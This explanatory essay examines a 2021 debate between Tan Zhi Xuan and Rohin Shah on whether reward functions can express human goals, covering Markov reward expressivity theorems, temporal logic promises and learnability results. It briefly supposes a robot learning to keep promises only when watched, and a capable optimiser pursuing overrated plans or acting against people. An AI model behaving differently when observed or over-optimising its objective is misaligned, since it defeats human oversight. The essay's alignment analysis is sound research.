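# Can reward produce planning and logic, and can pretraining replace learning human values as a reward function?

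## The 2021 exchange and the ideas it rests on

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to earn high scores. Engineers have used it to build game-playing programs, control robots and, more recently, turn language models into assistants. Some researchers have also used its terms to describe people. In their view, a person's values work like a scoring rule, and a machine could learn what the person wants by working out that rule.

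In January 2021 two researchers disagreed, in the comments under a published talk, about how much that vocabulary can describe. Tan Zhi Xuan, then a doctoral student at MIT, argued that describing people's goals in terms of reward hides how those goals relate to one another, and that programs trained on reward would probably miss that structure too. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, replied that an AI system could learn what people want from a large body of human text, and that reward would then only need to steer its behaviour. They were writing almost two years before ChatGPT's release, and both were guessing about systems that nobody had yet built. Researchers have since built many of them.

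### Rewards, returns and losses

An agent is whatever chooses the actions: a robot, a chess program, a language model composing an answer. At each step it is in some state, takes an action and arrives in a new state. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses, and the reward function is a rule that gives a number to each step. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, use these terms throughout. Training adjusts the policy to make the discounted sum of the rewards large. If the rewards are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, that sum, which the textbook calls the return, is

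G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

For example, an office robot with a nearly flat battery could deliver a letter at once for a reward of 5, after which the battery dies and it earns nothing more. Or it could charge first for a reward of −1, spend the second step travelling for 0, and deliver a heavy parcel on the third step for 10. With γ = 0.9, the letter is worth 5 and charging first is worth −1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 7.1, so a good policy charges. With γ = 0.5, charging first is worth only −1 + 0 + 0.25 × 10 = 1.5, so a good policy delivers the letter. In both cases, the reward function only gives charging a −1, and the robot has to discover that charging is a step towards delivering the parcel.

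The central hypothesis of *Reinforcement Learning*, which it calls the reward hypothesis, is that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of one such number. Whether that is true depends first on expressiveness, meaning which tasks or preferences a formalism can represent. The simplest kind of reward, a Markov reward, depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Suppose the office wants to reward the robot for delivering a parcel only if it collected a signature at an earlier stop, but the state records only the robot's position. No Markov reward can do this, because a delivery with the signature and one without it have the same state, action and next state. Adding one bit to the state to record whether the robot collected the signature solves the problem.

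An agent can still learn the wrong thing from a reward that specifies the task perfectly. Suppose the robot borrows tools and earns a reward whenever it returns one on the agreed day, and the owner happened to be watching every time during training. The robot could learn to return what it promised to return, or to return tools to people who are watching, and both rules fit the training data equally well. Which one it learns depends on its inductive bias, which is what a learner tends to conclude when its data leave several answers open. This bias comes from the network's design, the training procedure and anything the network learned earlier. More reward of the same kind will not correct it, because both rules earn the same amount.

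For language models, "anything the network learned earlier" includes a great deal, because developers begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a large body of data, mostly human text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was a pretrained model. In post-training, which comes later, developers use examples and rewards to turn the pretrained model into an assistant or an agent.

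Pretraining works by reducing a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted the next piece of text. Developers can train a model on reward in much the same way. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of its teaching material on policy training, describes the calculation. The program takes the logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to each action, multiplies it by the return of the episode in which the action occurred, averages the results and flips the sign. Reducing this number makes actions from high-return episodes more likely. In the robot's case, charging has a return of 7.1 and the letter has a return of 5. Training favors both choices, but their probabilities must add up to one, so charging, with the larger return, becomes more likely and the letter less likely.

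OpenAI warns that this is not an ordinary loss. In supervised learning the data set is fixed. Here the data come from the agent's current policy, so they change whenever the policy changes, and a robot that never tries the charging point will never see the 7.1. A pretrained model has an advantage because it already tries sensible things. David Silver and Richard Sutton wrote that strong priors from human data reduced the reliance on exploration, in a passage quoted in *The Era of Experience Has an Unsolved Technical Alignment Problem*, a later post on reward-trained systems.

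### Xuan's case against thinking in rewards

In the talk "AI Alignment, Philosophical Pluralism, and the Relevance of Non-Western Philosophy", Xuan argued that alignment research, which tries to build AI systems that act as people want them to, drew on too narrow a range of philosophy. One of the five habits Xuan listed was a Humean picture of motivation, after David Hume, in which desires move people and researchers model those desires as reward signals. A Kantian picture leaves more room for commitments, intentions and moral principles.

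Shah answered that the formalism is less narrow than that. Researchers often let reward depend on actions or on the agent's whole history, and a reward over histories can express any view, even if some views fit it awkwardly. Xuan agreed that reward functions can express more or less anything on "a sufficiently extended state space", which is the signature trick from the robot example taken as far as it can go, but had two other objections.

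One concerned habits of thought. Many human goals are subgoals in a larger plan, and people can give reasons for what they want or plan. Xuan thinks that describing all of this as "reward" tends to make people lose sight of it, and that "reasons for action" and "motivational states" are better terms. The choice of terms matters to anyone who tries to work out what a person wants by watching. An observer who thinks only in rewards may see the robot charging every day and conclude that it likes charging, while one who thinks in plans will ask what the charging is for and expect it to stop once there are no more parcels.

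Xuan's own research took the second line. In other comments from the same period, Xuan described plans to model people as hierarchical planners, who break an abstract goal into concrete tasks, and to infer both goals and subgoals from what they do. Xuan and colleagues had already built a model of an agent that searches for a plan with a fixed computation budget. If the budget runs out before the search reaches the goal, the agent heads for the most promising intermediate state it has found. The model separates how good the agent is at searching from how long it searches, which roughly correspond to competence and effort. An observer using this model can see someone fail to reach a goal without concluding that she never wanted it.

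Xuan's other complaint was that even if a reward function can state a task, the agent may not learn the task from it or generalise in the right way. Xuan used promises as the example. Xuan thought deep reinforcement learning, where the policy is a large neural network, was unlikely to produce a concept of promises that holds up in new situations unless designers gave the network an inductive bias towards structures like the formulas of linear temporal logic. This logic is a formal language for what must hold always, eventually or until something else happens. The robot that returns tools only to people who are watching lacks such a concept of promises. Xuan saw a relation to a theorem by Stuart Armstrong about the limits of inferring values from behaviour. The claim about deep reinforcement learning was a prediction, and Xuan offered no experiment to support it.

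One obvious way out, which Xuan raised, is to define the reward over logical formulas or have the system search for a short program that computes the reward. Xuan answered that this is no longer "reward" as people in the field typically use the word. Some followers of Hume make a similar move when they insist that reason motivates us only because we desire to follow it, which may be true but misses why anyone called those motives "reasons" to begin with. Xuan's answer seems only half right, because a reward computed from a formula still meets the definition. It is a number for each step, and the usual algorithms will still maximise the sum. But if the agent then keeps its promises, much of that success comes from the logic the designer put into the formula, so it is weak evidence that reward training finds such structure by itself.

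### Shah's reply

Shah restated the worry in two parts: reward may come with the wrong inductive biases, and it may be a poor framework for thinking because it gives too little weight to logic and hierarchical planning. He said he broadly agreed with both, if the plan is to learn human values explicitly.

Shah had his own evidence against that plan. A few weeks earlier, on the podcast AXRP (2020), he had described experiments in which a network learned a planning module and a reward together, trained only to match human behaviour. Together they reproduced the behaviour, but the learned reward was close to arbitrary, and an agent that optimised it got, on average, basically none of the true reward. Shah said the method gives nonsense without further assumptions.

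His alternative did not require a statement of human values. He expected people to give AI systems particular tasks, such as suggesting good policies for student debt or investing a sum of money without too much risk, then tasks of increasing scope, up to running a whole company. He worried that a very capable system might pursue such a task in a goal-directed way and choose plans that work against people, in the worst case to the point of extinction. To prevent that, he argued, researchers need a general method for building systems that pursue a specific task "interpreted the way we meant it to be interpreted", not a definition of "the good". He expected markets, regulation and public pressure to settle which tasks people choose, much as they do for other technologies.

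Under this plan, knowledge of what people want "comes from something like GPT-3 pretraining". The system can invent whatever concepts best represent what it knows, including what it knows about human wishes. Shah compared reward functions to loss functions, as ways of "incentivizing particular kinds of outputs".

A reward function can therefore be used in two ways. Reward as representation means using the function to state what people value, with the system then meant to maximise it. Reward as training signal means using it as a loss function is used, to make some outputs more likely, without claiming that it states what people value. The distinction matters because a training signal can be crude and still work. Suppose a manager tells an office assistant to clear her desk before visitors arrive, and a rater gives a high score when the papers end up in a neat pile and a low score when they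 end up in the bin. If pretraining has already given the system the ordinary concept of clearing a desk, the scores may not need to define tidiness, since they only have to pick out that concept from among others. If pretraining has not, the system must learn the concept from the scores, and Xuan's worry about generalisation applies in full.

Shah granted that one might reasonably expect, in advance, that training of this sort would not be enough to produce logical and hierarchical behaviour. But he thought that GPT, AlphaStar (DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II) and the other successes of those years "should make you rethink that judgment".

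Of his two examples, AlphaStar is the better evidence about reward. GPT-3 learned by prediction, without reward, so whatever grasp of logic it had is evidence for pretraining. Neither addressed the main question in Xuan's example, which was whether a learned rule still holds in cases unlike the training cases. Xuan also saw recent progress differently, saying that where data are scarce and systems must generalise quickly, most of it had come from combining neural networks with symbolic methods, which manipulate explicit structures such as rules, plans or search trees. Even AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, counts as an example if one regards its tree search, which its designers built in, as symbolic. Shah expected such hybrids to be useful but saw no new alignment problem in them.

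### Is common sense any easier than ethics?

Shah's plan depends on the phrase "the way we meant it". A system needs common sense to do what people meant, and Xuan doubted that requiring common sense is much less demanding than requiring a definition of the good. Common sense includes social and moral knowledge, which is normative because it concerns what people ought to do as well as what they do. Personal assistants and caretaking robots also have no neat boundary around their tasks. An assistant that answers a family's messages, for example, has to know what is tactful and what it should keep private. Xuan accepted that following common sense is easier than solving moral philosophy, but if philosophy is common sense applied to itself, solving common sense is most of the work of solving moral philosophy.

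Shah replied that children learn to follow common sense without any explicit theory of ethics. He acknowledged that evolution may have built the relevant concepts into the brain's priors and learning algorithm, which would be another case of inductive bias. Children therefore show that a learner with a human brain can manage without a theory, but what a neural network would need remains open. Shah also thought that any sufficiently good imitation of people must contain common sense at least implicitly, and that GPT-3 already showed knowledge of some of it, though he did not claim that GPT-3 acts in accordance with that knowledge.

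Shah took normativity to mean that the answer depends on who is judging. Aliens who had never met a human could not build a machine with human common sense, because they would have nothing to learn it from. But human common sense leaves traces in what people do and write, and a learner with access to them should be able to recover it. That is a fair answer to the charge that normative knowledge is unlearnable, but Xuan had claimed only that it is about as hard to get right as ethics. Whose common sense a system recovers is a separate question, and Xuan's later work continued to address it. *Tan Zhi Xuan*, a staff profile from the Singapore research agency A*STAR, lists "Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment", a 2025 article with Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton. On *Beyond Preference Alignment*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Xuan presented the article as a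 critique of alignment built on people's preferences, with social roles and norms as the alternative.

Another participant in the thread asked Shah why common sense should be learnable and values not, since children learn right from wrong too. Shah was willing to assume that an AI system would learn right from wrong about as well as a child does. But he denied that this would be good enough if the system then optimised as hard as possible for what it had learned was right. Mistakes are tolerable in a system that does not optimise so hard.

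For example, suppose a system chooses among a million plans and judges them soundly, except for ten terrible plans that it rates far too highly. It will hardly ever choose one of the ten if it takes an ordinary plan that looks decent, but it will almost always choose one if it searches the whole million for the highest rating, because overrated plans tend to rank at the top.

The participant was not satisfied. If such a system were told to build the best spaceship it can, using common sense, it might recognise the request as silly, build a normal spaceship and stop, or it might turn the whole galaxy into spaceship through a long series of steps that each look sensible. Shah conceded that "common sense" was a placeholder for something more precise that researchers still had to work out. Reward training adds a difficulty that neither raised at this point, because it is itself a search for whatever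 scores highest. Even if nobody asks the finished system to maximise anything, training may already have found the overrated plans and made them habits.

### Four claims

The two agreed on more than the length of the thread suggests. They left four claims open, and later evidence can support or count against each one separately.

1. Reward can state the task. Xuan and Shah both accepted this for a rich enough state. The open matter is how much history or logic a designer must add to the state before it holds, and whether a simple Markov reward is ever enough for the tasks people care about.

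2. Reward training finds the right structure. Shah thought that recent successes made this much more likely than it had seemed. Xuan expected agents to miss concepts such as promising unless their designers built in a bias towards logical form.

3. Pretraining supplies knowledge of human values. Shah's plan needs this, and GPT-3 was his early evidence. It would fail if models learned only the surface of how people talk about values, or learned some people's values and missed others'.

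4. Reward used only as a signal leaves that knowledge in charge of behaviour. This is the gap that Shah's caveat about GPT-3 marks, between knowing what people want and acting on it. Much depends on the amount of reward training. In the discussion under *The Era of Experience Has an Unsolved Technical Alignment Problem*, one comment put the vast majority of the behavioural tendencies of the language models of its day down to pretraining, with only a little reinforcement learning on top. The post itself was about future systems in which reinforcement learning plays a much larger part, and there a system's knowledge of what people want could count for much less in what it does.

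## A task that a simple reward cannot state: choose either way, but be consistent

Xuan and Shah agreed that a reward function can express almost any task if the state contains enough information. A small example shows what information the state might need.

An office robot drives down one corridor and then a second. In each, it meets people coming the other way and has to pass them on the left or right. The office manager doesn't mind which side the robot uses, as long as it uses the same side in both corridors. She accepts the policies "always left" and "always right" and rejects the two that switch sides.

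Suppose the state records only which corridor the robot is in, and the robot reaches the second corridor whichever side it took in the first. A Markov reward then comes down to four numbers: L₁ and R₁ for passing on the left or right in the first corridor, and L₂ and R₂ for the second. The returns are:

- always left: L₁ + γL₂
- always right: R₁ + γR₂
- left, then right: L₁ + γR₂
- right, then left: R₁ + γL₂

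The two consistent policies have the same total return as the two mixed ones, because each total contains all four terms once. If both consistent policies are optimal, with return V, the mixed policies' returns must add up to 2V. Neither can exceed V, so both equal V and are optimal too. Left and right are then equally good in each corridor. Requiring only that both consistent policies beat both mixed ones doesn't help, because the consistent policies would then need a larger total return, which is impossible.

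As with the parcel signature, the problem disappears if the state also records the first choice. The second corridor then becomes two states, "second corridor after passing on the left" and "second corridor after passing on the right". The manager can give a reward of 1 for using the same side again and 0 for everything else. Both consistent policies now earn γ and both mixed ones earn 0.

She could also avoid the problem by picking a side herself. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a Markov reward can make any policy optimal if the policy assigns one action to each state. A reward of 1 for every pass on the left gives her a consistent robot. That may be good enough for a training signal, but it misstates what she wants. If a trolley blocks the left side of the first corridor, a robot that maximises this reward will pass on the right there and then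 switch to the left, instead of staying on the right.

Her wish is a very small version of the commitments Xuan had in mind. Neither side is correct until the robot chooses one, and after that only the chosen side is correct.

### Which tasks fail, and how to find out

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, separated the question of what a task is from the question of how a designer can convey it through reward. They gave three definitions of a task:

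- A set of acceptable policies. A reward expresses the task if all acceptable policies are optimal from the start state and all others earn less. In a looser version, the acceptable policies may differ in return as long as each one beats every unacceptable policy.
- A partial ordering of policies, in which the designer ranks some policies above others. The returns must reproduce that ranking.
- A partial ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. With this a designer can ask an agent to reach a goal safely within thirty steps, or else to reach a subgoal within twenty.

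They proved that for each definition there is some environment and some task that no Markov reward expresses. Their proof uses the reverse of the corridor task, where the agent must choose different actions in two states. Another of their examples is a grid in which the agent may move in any direction but must always move in the same one. Changing the discount factor does not make such tasks expressible, and the corridor argument works for any γ.

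A later article, *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026), slightly overstates the theorem by wording it as if every finite environment had an inexpressible task. An environment with a single state is a counterexample, because a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the others expresses any set of acceptable policies there.

The 2021 work also gives a procedure for finding a suitable reward when one exists. It first computes how often each policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. "Always left", for example, counts as going left once in the first corridor and γ times in the second. A policy's return is the sum of these discounted counts, each multiplied by its unknown reward, so requiring one policy to beat another by at least some margin ε gives a linear inequality. Linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity under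 such inequalities, then finds the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If the largest ε is above zero, those rewards express the task, but if it is zero, as in the corridors, no Markov reward does.

To keep the program small, the procedure compares the acceptable policies only with policies that differ from one of them in a single state. This is enough because a bad policy that is improved one state at a time must become one of these neighbours before it becomes the best policy.

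The running time is polynomial in the size of the environment and of the task description, but the description can be enormous. With 20 states and three actions there are about 3.5 billion policies, and a complete ranking must include all of them. Abel and colleagues also found that if the rewards must come from a finite list, such as 0 and 1, the problem becomes NP-hard, meaning no efficient general method is known. And a task that has a suitable reward in each of two environments may have no single reward that works in both, which makes the problem harder for a designer who does not know where the agent will operate.

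The four policies in the corridors give 15 possible sets of acceptable policies. A Markov reward can express 9 of these sets under the strict standard and 13 under the looser one. The two it cannot express under either standard are "be consistent" and "switch sides".

Abel and colleagues made the equivalent count by sampling. Their environments usually had four states, three actions and a γ of 0.95, and for each data point they ran the procedure on 200 random sets of acceptable policies. They varied six features, including the number of states and the number of acceptable policies. In nearly every setting some tasks had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became more different from each other. Random tasks are a poor guide to the tasks people want, so the exact shares matter less than the presence of failures among tasks that nobody had designed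 to fail.

A second experiment tested whether an agent could learn from a reward that the procedure had designed. The agent moved on a four-by-three grid with a wall, a goal and a fire, and each move had a 35% chance of slipping sideways. The designers accepted two policies, both extremely cautious near the fire. Over 50 runs of 250 episodes, the agent quickly learned an acceptable policy from the designed reward. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled slightly short of fully matching an acceptable policy. This is mild evidence at best, because the procedure had built the reward from the acceptable policies and the agent had few states to learn about.

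### Fairness, caution and a way back

Skalse and Abate set a stricter standard than picking out a set of acceptable policies. They count a task as expressed only if the reward ranks all policies as the designer would. Their reason is that training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the mediocre ones correctly. They examined three families of tasks and found that Markov rewards cannot express most of the tasks in each.

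Multi-objective tasks combine several rewards by some rule. Skalse and Abate proved that a single Markov reward can reproduce the resulting ranking of policies only if a weighted sum of the separate rewards can too. That excludes, for instance, ranking policies by their lowest expected reward. Suppose the robot has time for one delivery, and both legal and sales want it. Going to legal gives expected rewards of 1 for legal and 0 for sales, going to sales gives 0 and 1, and tossing a coin gives ½ and ½. The coin toss ranks first under this rule because its lowest expected reward is ½, while the lowest for each of the other policies is 0. Under any single reward, the coin toss has the average of the two deliveries' expected rewards, so it can never beat both.

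Many people think a coin toss is the fair way to settle two equal claims, so this preference is not unusual. The economist John Harsanyi proved a related theorem in 1955, which states that under certain conditions a group's preferences must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

A Markov reward cannot express risk-sensitive tasks either, for a different reason. Someone may prefer a sure 5 to a 50% chance of 11 and otherwise nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists usually model such caution with a function that flattens as the total grows, such as the square root. The sure 5 then scores 2.24, and the gamble scores 1.66 on average. For a single payment, the designer can use these adjusted values as rewards. But if the agent receives 5 twice, the adjusted total should be √10, about 3.16, while the rewards add up to 4.47. The second payment should add less because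 the agent has already received the first, and a Markov reward cannot depend on earlier payments.

Skalse and Abate showed that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, the return from one equals the return from the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. Neither constant changes the agent's attitude to risk. But the proof includes trajectories that may be impossible in a particular environment. Where paths branch and never meet again, each state determines its own past, so a designer who knows the environment in detail can build caution into the reward.

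Their third family, modal tasks, concerns what an agent could do as well as what it does. An example is the instruction to always remain able to return to the start. Suppose the robot enters a storeroom. In one building the door opens from the inside, and in another it locks behind the robot. The state and the action are the same in both, so a reward that fits the first building is wrong in the second. Skalse and Abate proved that every modal task has a matching ordinary reward in any one environment, but that no ordinary reward matches it in all environments unless the task does not depend on what is possible. This failure is weaker than the other two, but it is still serious for a designer who trains a robot in simulation and then sends it into a real building.

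Specialised algorithms exist for some tasks in each of the three families, so the limits apply to a single Markov reward and the usual way of maximising it. A designer can sometimes avoid them by changing the method.

### When a Markov reward is enough

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, started from preferences and asked which ones a Markov reward can represent. The preferences compare histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and gambles over histories. A Markov reward can represent them exactly when they meet five conditions:

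1. Completeness: for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
2. Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
3. Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change which of them is better.
4. Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Temporal γ-indifference: an earlier event can shrink the importance of a later difference but cannot reverse it.

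John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used conditions 1 to 4 in their theory of rational choice in the 1940s. They guarantee that each whole history has a utility u. One can then define the reward for any event as the change it makes in u. This makes the reward hypothesis true almost by definition, but computing that reward may require a complete memory of the past.

The fifth condition removes the need for memory. Write t·A for "event t happens, then A". The condition amounts to

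u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1 that may differ from event to event. With all five conditions in place, u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h) for any history h, which is the familiar discounted sum with a variable discount.

In the corridors, let A be passing on the left in the second corridor and B passing on the right. The manager prefers A after a first pass on the left and B after a first pass on the right, so the left-hand side of the equation is positive in the first case and negative in the second. But both values must equal u(A) − u(B) times some non-negative number, and no value of u(A) − u(B) allows that. Promises, gratitude and the wish not to eat the same lunch twice break the condition in the same way. For example, lending a drill to one neighbour rather than another may be worse on an ordinary day but better after promising it to him.

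People's values may break other conditions too. Completeness fails if someone cannot rank justice against mercy, which is different from being indifferent between them.

A limit on an average can violate independence. Suppose a manager wants an assistant to save as many hours as possible while causing at most one complaint a week on average. She prefers a plan that saves 5 hours with no complaints to one that saves 8 hours with two complaints, because the second exceeds the limit. Suppose each plan is then replaced by a coin toss between that plan and doing nothing. The first toss saves 2.5 hours on average with no complaints, and the second saves 4 hours on average with an average of one complaint. Both are within the limit, so she now prefers the second.

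Continuity fails if some outcome is so bad that no gain justifies any chance of it. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, show that the agent then needs two numbers instead of a single reward. It compares options on safety first and uses ordinary reward only to break ties. In their example, an agent gives up a high reward when another route is safer, but pursues it when both routes are equally dangerous. A large penalty only approximates this preference. With a penalty of one million, an agent will still accept a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster for any gain above 0.001. People may not hold this preference themselves, since those who say that safety comes first still accept the risk of driving to work.

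Psychologists have documented many ways in which people violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. Bowling and colleagues reply that what people want is distinct from how they pursue it. This answers the objection when people violate a condition by mistake, but not when they understand the condition and reject it, as the defender of the fair coin toss may well do.

### Putting the past into the state

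The usual reply is that a designer can add history to the state. This works for the corridors and for caution about risk, where the state can include the total reward received so far. In general, it fixes violations of the fifth condition. It doesn't help with incomparable values or infinitely bad outcomes, because a reward over whole histories still gives each option a single number and still averages outcomes by their probability. Shah's remark that a reward over histories can express any view was therefore slightly too strong.

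The coin toss is a borderline case. Recording past deliveries doesn't help, but recording the toss does, because the manager can then reward a delivery to legal more when it follows a fair toss than when it doesn't. A designer can accommodate many tasks if the description of what happened is detailed enough. But each time she has to know which fact was missing, and that is the kind of structure Xuan thought the word "reward" obscured. Defending the formalism this way therefore means conceding much of Xuan's point.

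Including earlier choices in the state can also greatly increase the number of states. Suppose the robot must keep to one side through 20 corridors. If the state contains every earlier choice, there are 1,048,575 states. The manager needs only a record of whether the robot has kept left so far, kept right so far or already switched, which takes 57 states.

*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) gives a general rule for finding the smallest sufficient memory when a problem has a fixed end. The rule merges two histories if they lead to the same physical state, the person is indifferent between them whatever plan follows, and this remains true after every possible next step. In the corridors, it would merge all the histories in which the robot has already switched. But the rule requires the person's preferences over complete histories as input,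 so it can only simplify values that somebody has already specified, and specifying human values is the hard part. Reward machines, small automata that track the relevant events, can also keep the memory small.

Even when two descriptions of a goal are equivalent, one may be easier to use. Abel and Ho compare "eat out less" with "cook at home more". The two goals favour much the same behaviour, but it is easier to start planning from a dish to cook than from all the restaurants to avoid. Likewise, they attribute much of the appeal of Markov rewards to efficient computation, because an algorithm can work out the value of a state from the values of the states that follow it. This has little to do with how many goals such rewards can express. The distinction between ease of use and expressiveness supports Xuan's complaint about habits of thought, which doesn't require any goal to be strictly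 impossible to express.

A language model's state is normally all the text so far, so it already includes much of the past. A designer can score a whole answer for consistency without adding anything to the state. But almost every long text is new to the model, so it has to generalise from the texts that earned rewards.

Theorems about expressiveness don't settle how it will do that, and Abel and colleagues explicitly left the learning process aside. Even with the corrected reward, the robot can go wrong as it did with the borrowed tools. If a cabinet always blocks the right side of the first corridor during training, the robot may learn "keep left" and then switch sides in a building where the left is blocked. The larger state also gives the robot more to learn, because it never visited the state "second corridor after passing on the right" during training. A robot that stores a separate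 value for each state has no information about that one, and a neural network can only extrapolate according to its inductive bias.

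## A promise written in temporal logic

A robot with the right record of past events can still learn the wrong rule from it. Xuan gave promises as an example, doubting that a network would learn them reliably from reward without a bias towards the formulas of linear temporal logic. This logic can express a promise in one line. Amir Pnueli brought it into computer science in 1977 to state what a program should do over time, and researchers have since used it to state what robots should do.

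### From a formula to a machine with two states

The logic begins with statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the robot promises a parcel" and "the robot delivers it". Operators then connect the steps. G means "at every step from now on", F means "now or at some later step", and X means "at the next step". A robot keeps its promises if its behaviour makes this formula true:

G(promise → F deliver)

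That is, always, if the robot promises, then it eventually delivers. An observer who wants to check this doesn't have to remember everything the robot has done. It is enough to know whether a promise is outstanding, and an automaton with two states can store that:

| Current state | What happens at this step | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| clear | a promise without a delivery | owed |
| clear | anything else | clear |
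| owed | a delivery | clear |
| owed | no delivery | owed |

If the automaton enters "owed" and stays there forever, the robot made a promise that it never kept. Otherwise the formula is true.

A reward machine is an automaton of this kind with a reward attached to each transition. The robot chooses its actions based on both its position and the machine's state, and the reward is Markov again. Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines in 2018, but *Rewarding Behaviors* had already described an algorithm that takes rewards attached to temporal formulas and automatically adds the necessary memory to the state.

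The designer still has to choose the reward values, and the formula does little to determine them. Suppose she gives a reward of 1 whenever the machine moves from "owed" to "clear". The robot can then earn more by promising parcels all day, including parcels that nobody wants. If she gives −1 for every step in "owed", the best policy is never to promise anything, which also makes the formula true. To get a robot that makes useful promises and keeps them, she has to reward usefulness separately.

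The formula is also a crude model of promising, because it leaves out things that anyone who understands promises already knows. If the robot promises one parcel to legal and another to sales, a single delivery moves the machine to "clear" while the other parcel is still outstanding. A separate symbol for each parcel fixes this, but only for parcels the designer anticipated. She also has to allow for people who no longer want their parcel, for example with G(promise → F(deliver or released)).

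Many promises have a deadline too. If the robot must deliver within five steps, the machine needs seven states: "clear", five "owed" states (one for each number of steps left), and "broken".

### The price of breaking a promise

Suppose the robot promises a parcel to the lab while it is standing at the lab door. Delivering it now costs 1 in battery charge, and the robot won't be able to reach the lab again before the deadline. If it doesn't deliver, the machine enters "broken" five steps later and gives a reward of −p. With γ = 0.9, the two returns are:

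- deliver now: −1
- break the promise: −0.9⁵ × p, or about −0.59p

A robot that maximises its return delivers only if p is greater than 1/0.59, or about 1.69. With a deadline of 20 steps, p would have to be greater than 8.2, because the penalty comes later and is discounted more. Few people think a promise for next month is less binding than one for tomorrow just because the complaint will arrive later.

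A larger penalty makes the robot keep its promise at higher delivery costs, but it still breaks the promise if the cost is high enough. With p = 10, the threshold is 5.9. Companies often handle contracts with penalty clauses this way, which can be sensible business. But someone who has made a promise normally treats the matter as settled and doesn't reconsider it whenever a better offer comes along. In another comment, Xuan recommended the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on intentions, which describes plans as commitments of this sort. Xuan also argued there that AI systems need models of human intention because people cite their intentions as reasons for what they do.

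The designer could avoid deciding how much reward justifies breaking a promise by making the robot put the formula first and use ordinary reward only to break ties. Shakerinava and colleagues proposed this two-number arrangement for safety. But the robot would then give up any amount of reward for a slightly better chance of keeping a trivial promise. Most people would break a lunch date to take an injured stranger to hospital, so the designer would have to write such exceptions into the formula.

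Maximising the probability that the formula is true also leaves the robot with no reason to keep any promise after it breaks one. The formula with the deadline is then false forever, whatever the robot does next. A reward machine can handle this better by giving the penalty and then returning to "clear".

The exact size of the penalty matters less if the designer uses reward only as a training signal, because she is not claiming that a broken promise is worth exactly −10. If delivering never lowers reward by more than 5 during training, keeping a promise always earns more than breaking it. The robot may then learn "do what I promised" or "deliver if it lowers reward by less than 5.9", since both rules fit. If delivering sometimes lowers reward by 8, training rewards the robot for breaking those promises, and only the second rule fits. A penalty far larger than any loss from delivering in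 training keeps broken promises from being rewarded, but it doesn't determine which rule the robot learns.

### What a robot can learn by trying

A formula without a deadline causes a different problem, even when the robot has the formula and interprets it correctly. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) asked when an algorithm can guarantee good behaviour after a limited number of trials in an unknown environment.

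Their argument applies to a robot that must eventually bring a parcel to the lab and can call either of two lifts. One lift goes to the lab and the other to a basement with no way out, and the robot doesn't know which is which. Each time it calls a lift, the lift comes with probability q, and otherwise the robot stays where it is. Given unlimited time, the robot is certain to succeed if it always calls the right lift and certain to fail if it always calls the wrong one.

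During training, the robot can call the lifts N times and start again whenever it ends up somewhere. The probability that no lift comes in all those calls is (1 − q)ᴺ, and in that case the robot can only guess. For the probability of a wrong choice to be at most δ, it needs

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − q)

With δ = 0.1, this is at least 161 calls if q is 1%, and at least 16,094 if q is 0.01%. The robot doesn't know q, so it can never be sure it has made enough calls.

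Yang and colleagues proved that the same problem arises for every formula that isn't finitary. A formula is finitary if it is always settled as true or false within some fixed number of steps. They studied the usual guarantee in learning theory, which is that the learned policy is, with high probability, close to the best possible one, and that the number of trials needed depends only on the required accuracy and confidence and on the number of states and actions. All finitary formulas allow this guarantee in every environment, and no other formulas do.

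With a time limit, one number of training calls works for every q, because very rare events stop mattering. Suppose the robot gets only ten calls to reach the lab, and the designer accepts a policy whose chance of success is within 5 percentage points of the best. If q is at most 0.5%, even the right lift has less than a 5% chance of coming in ten calls, so either choice is good enough. If q is larger, 460 training calls give the robot at least about a 90% chance of seeing a lift come and learning where it goes.

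Besides putting a deadline on each promise, the designer has to limit the period that the formula covers. Take the formula "Always, if the robot promises, it delivers within five steps". A single late parcel can prove it false, but no finite record can prove it true, because the robot might still break a promise later. If one way of driving carries a tiny risk at every step that the robot will break down with a parcel on board, the robot will almost certainly break a promise in the long run, but a short trial may give no sign of this. "The robot keeps every promise from its 100-step shift within five steps" is settled by step 105, so the guarantee is available.

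Yang and colleagues also ran several existing algorithms on two small problems, one of them an abstract form of the lift problem. They varied q from 10% to 0.1% and allowed up to 100,000 samples. When q was smaller, the algorithms needed many more samples to have a 90% chance of learning a nearly optimal policy, as the theorem predicts.

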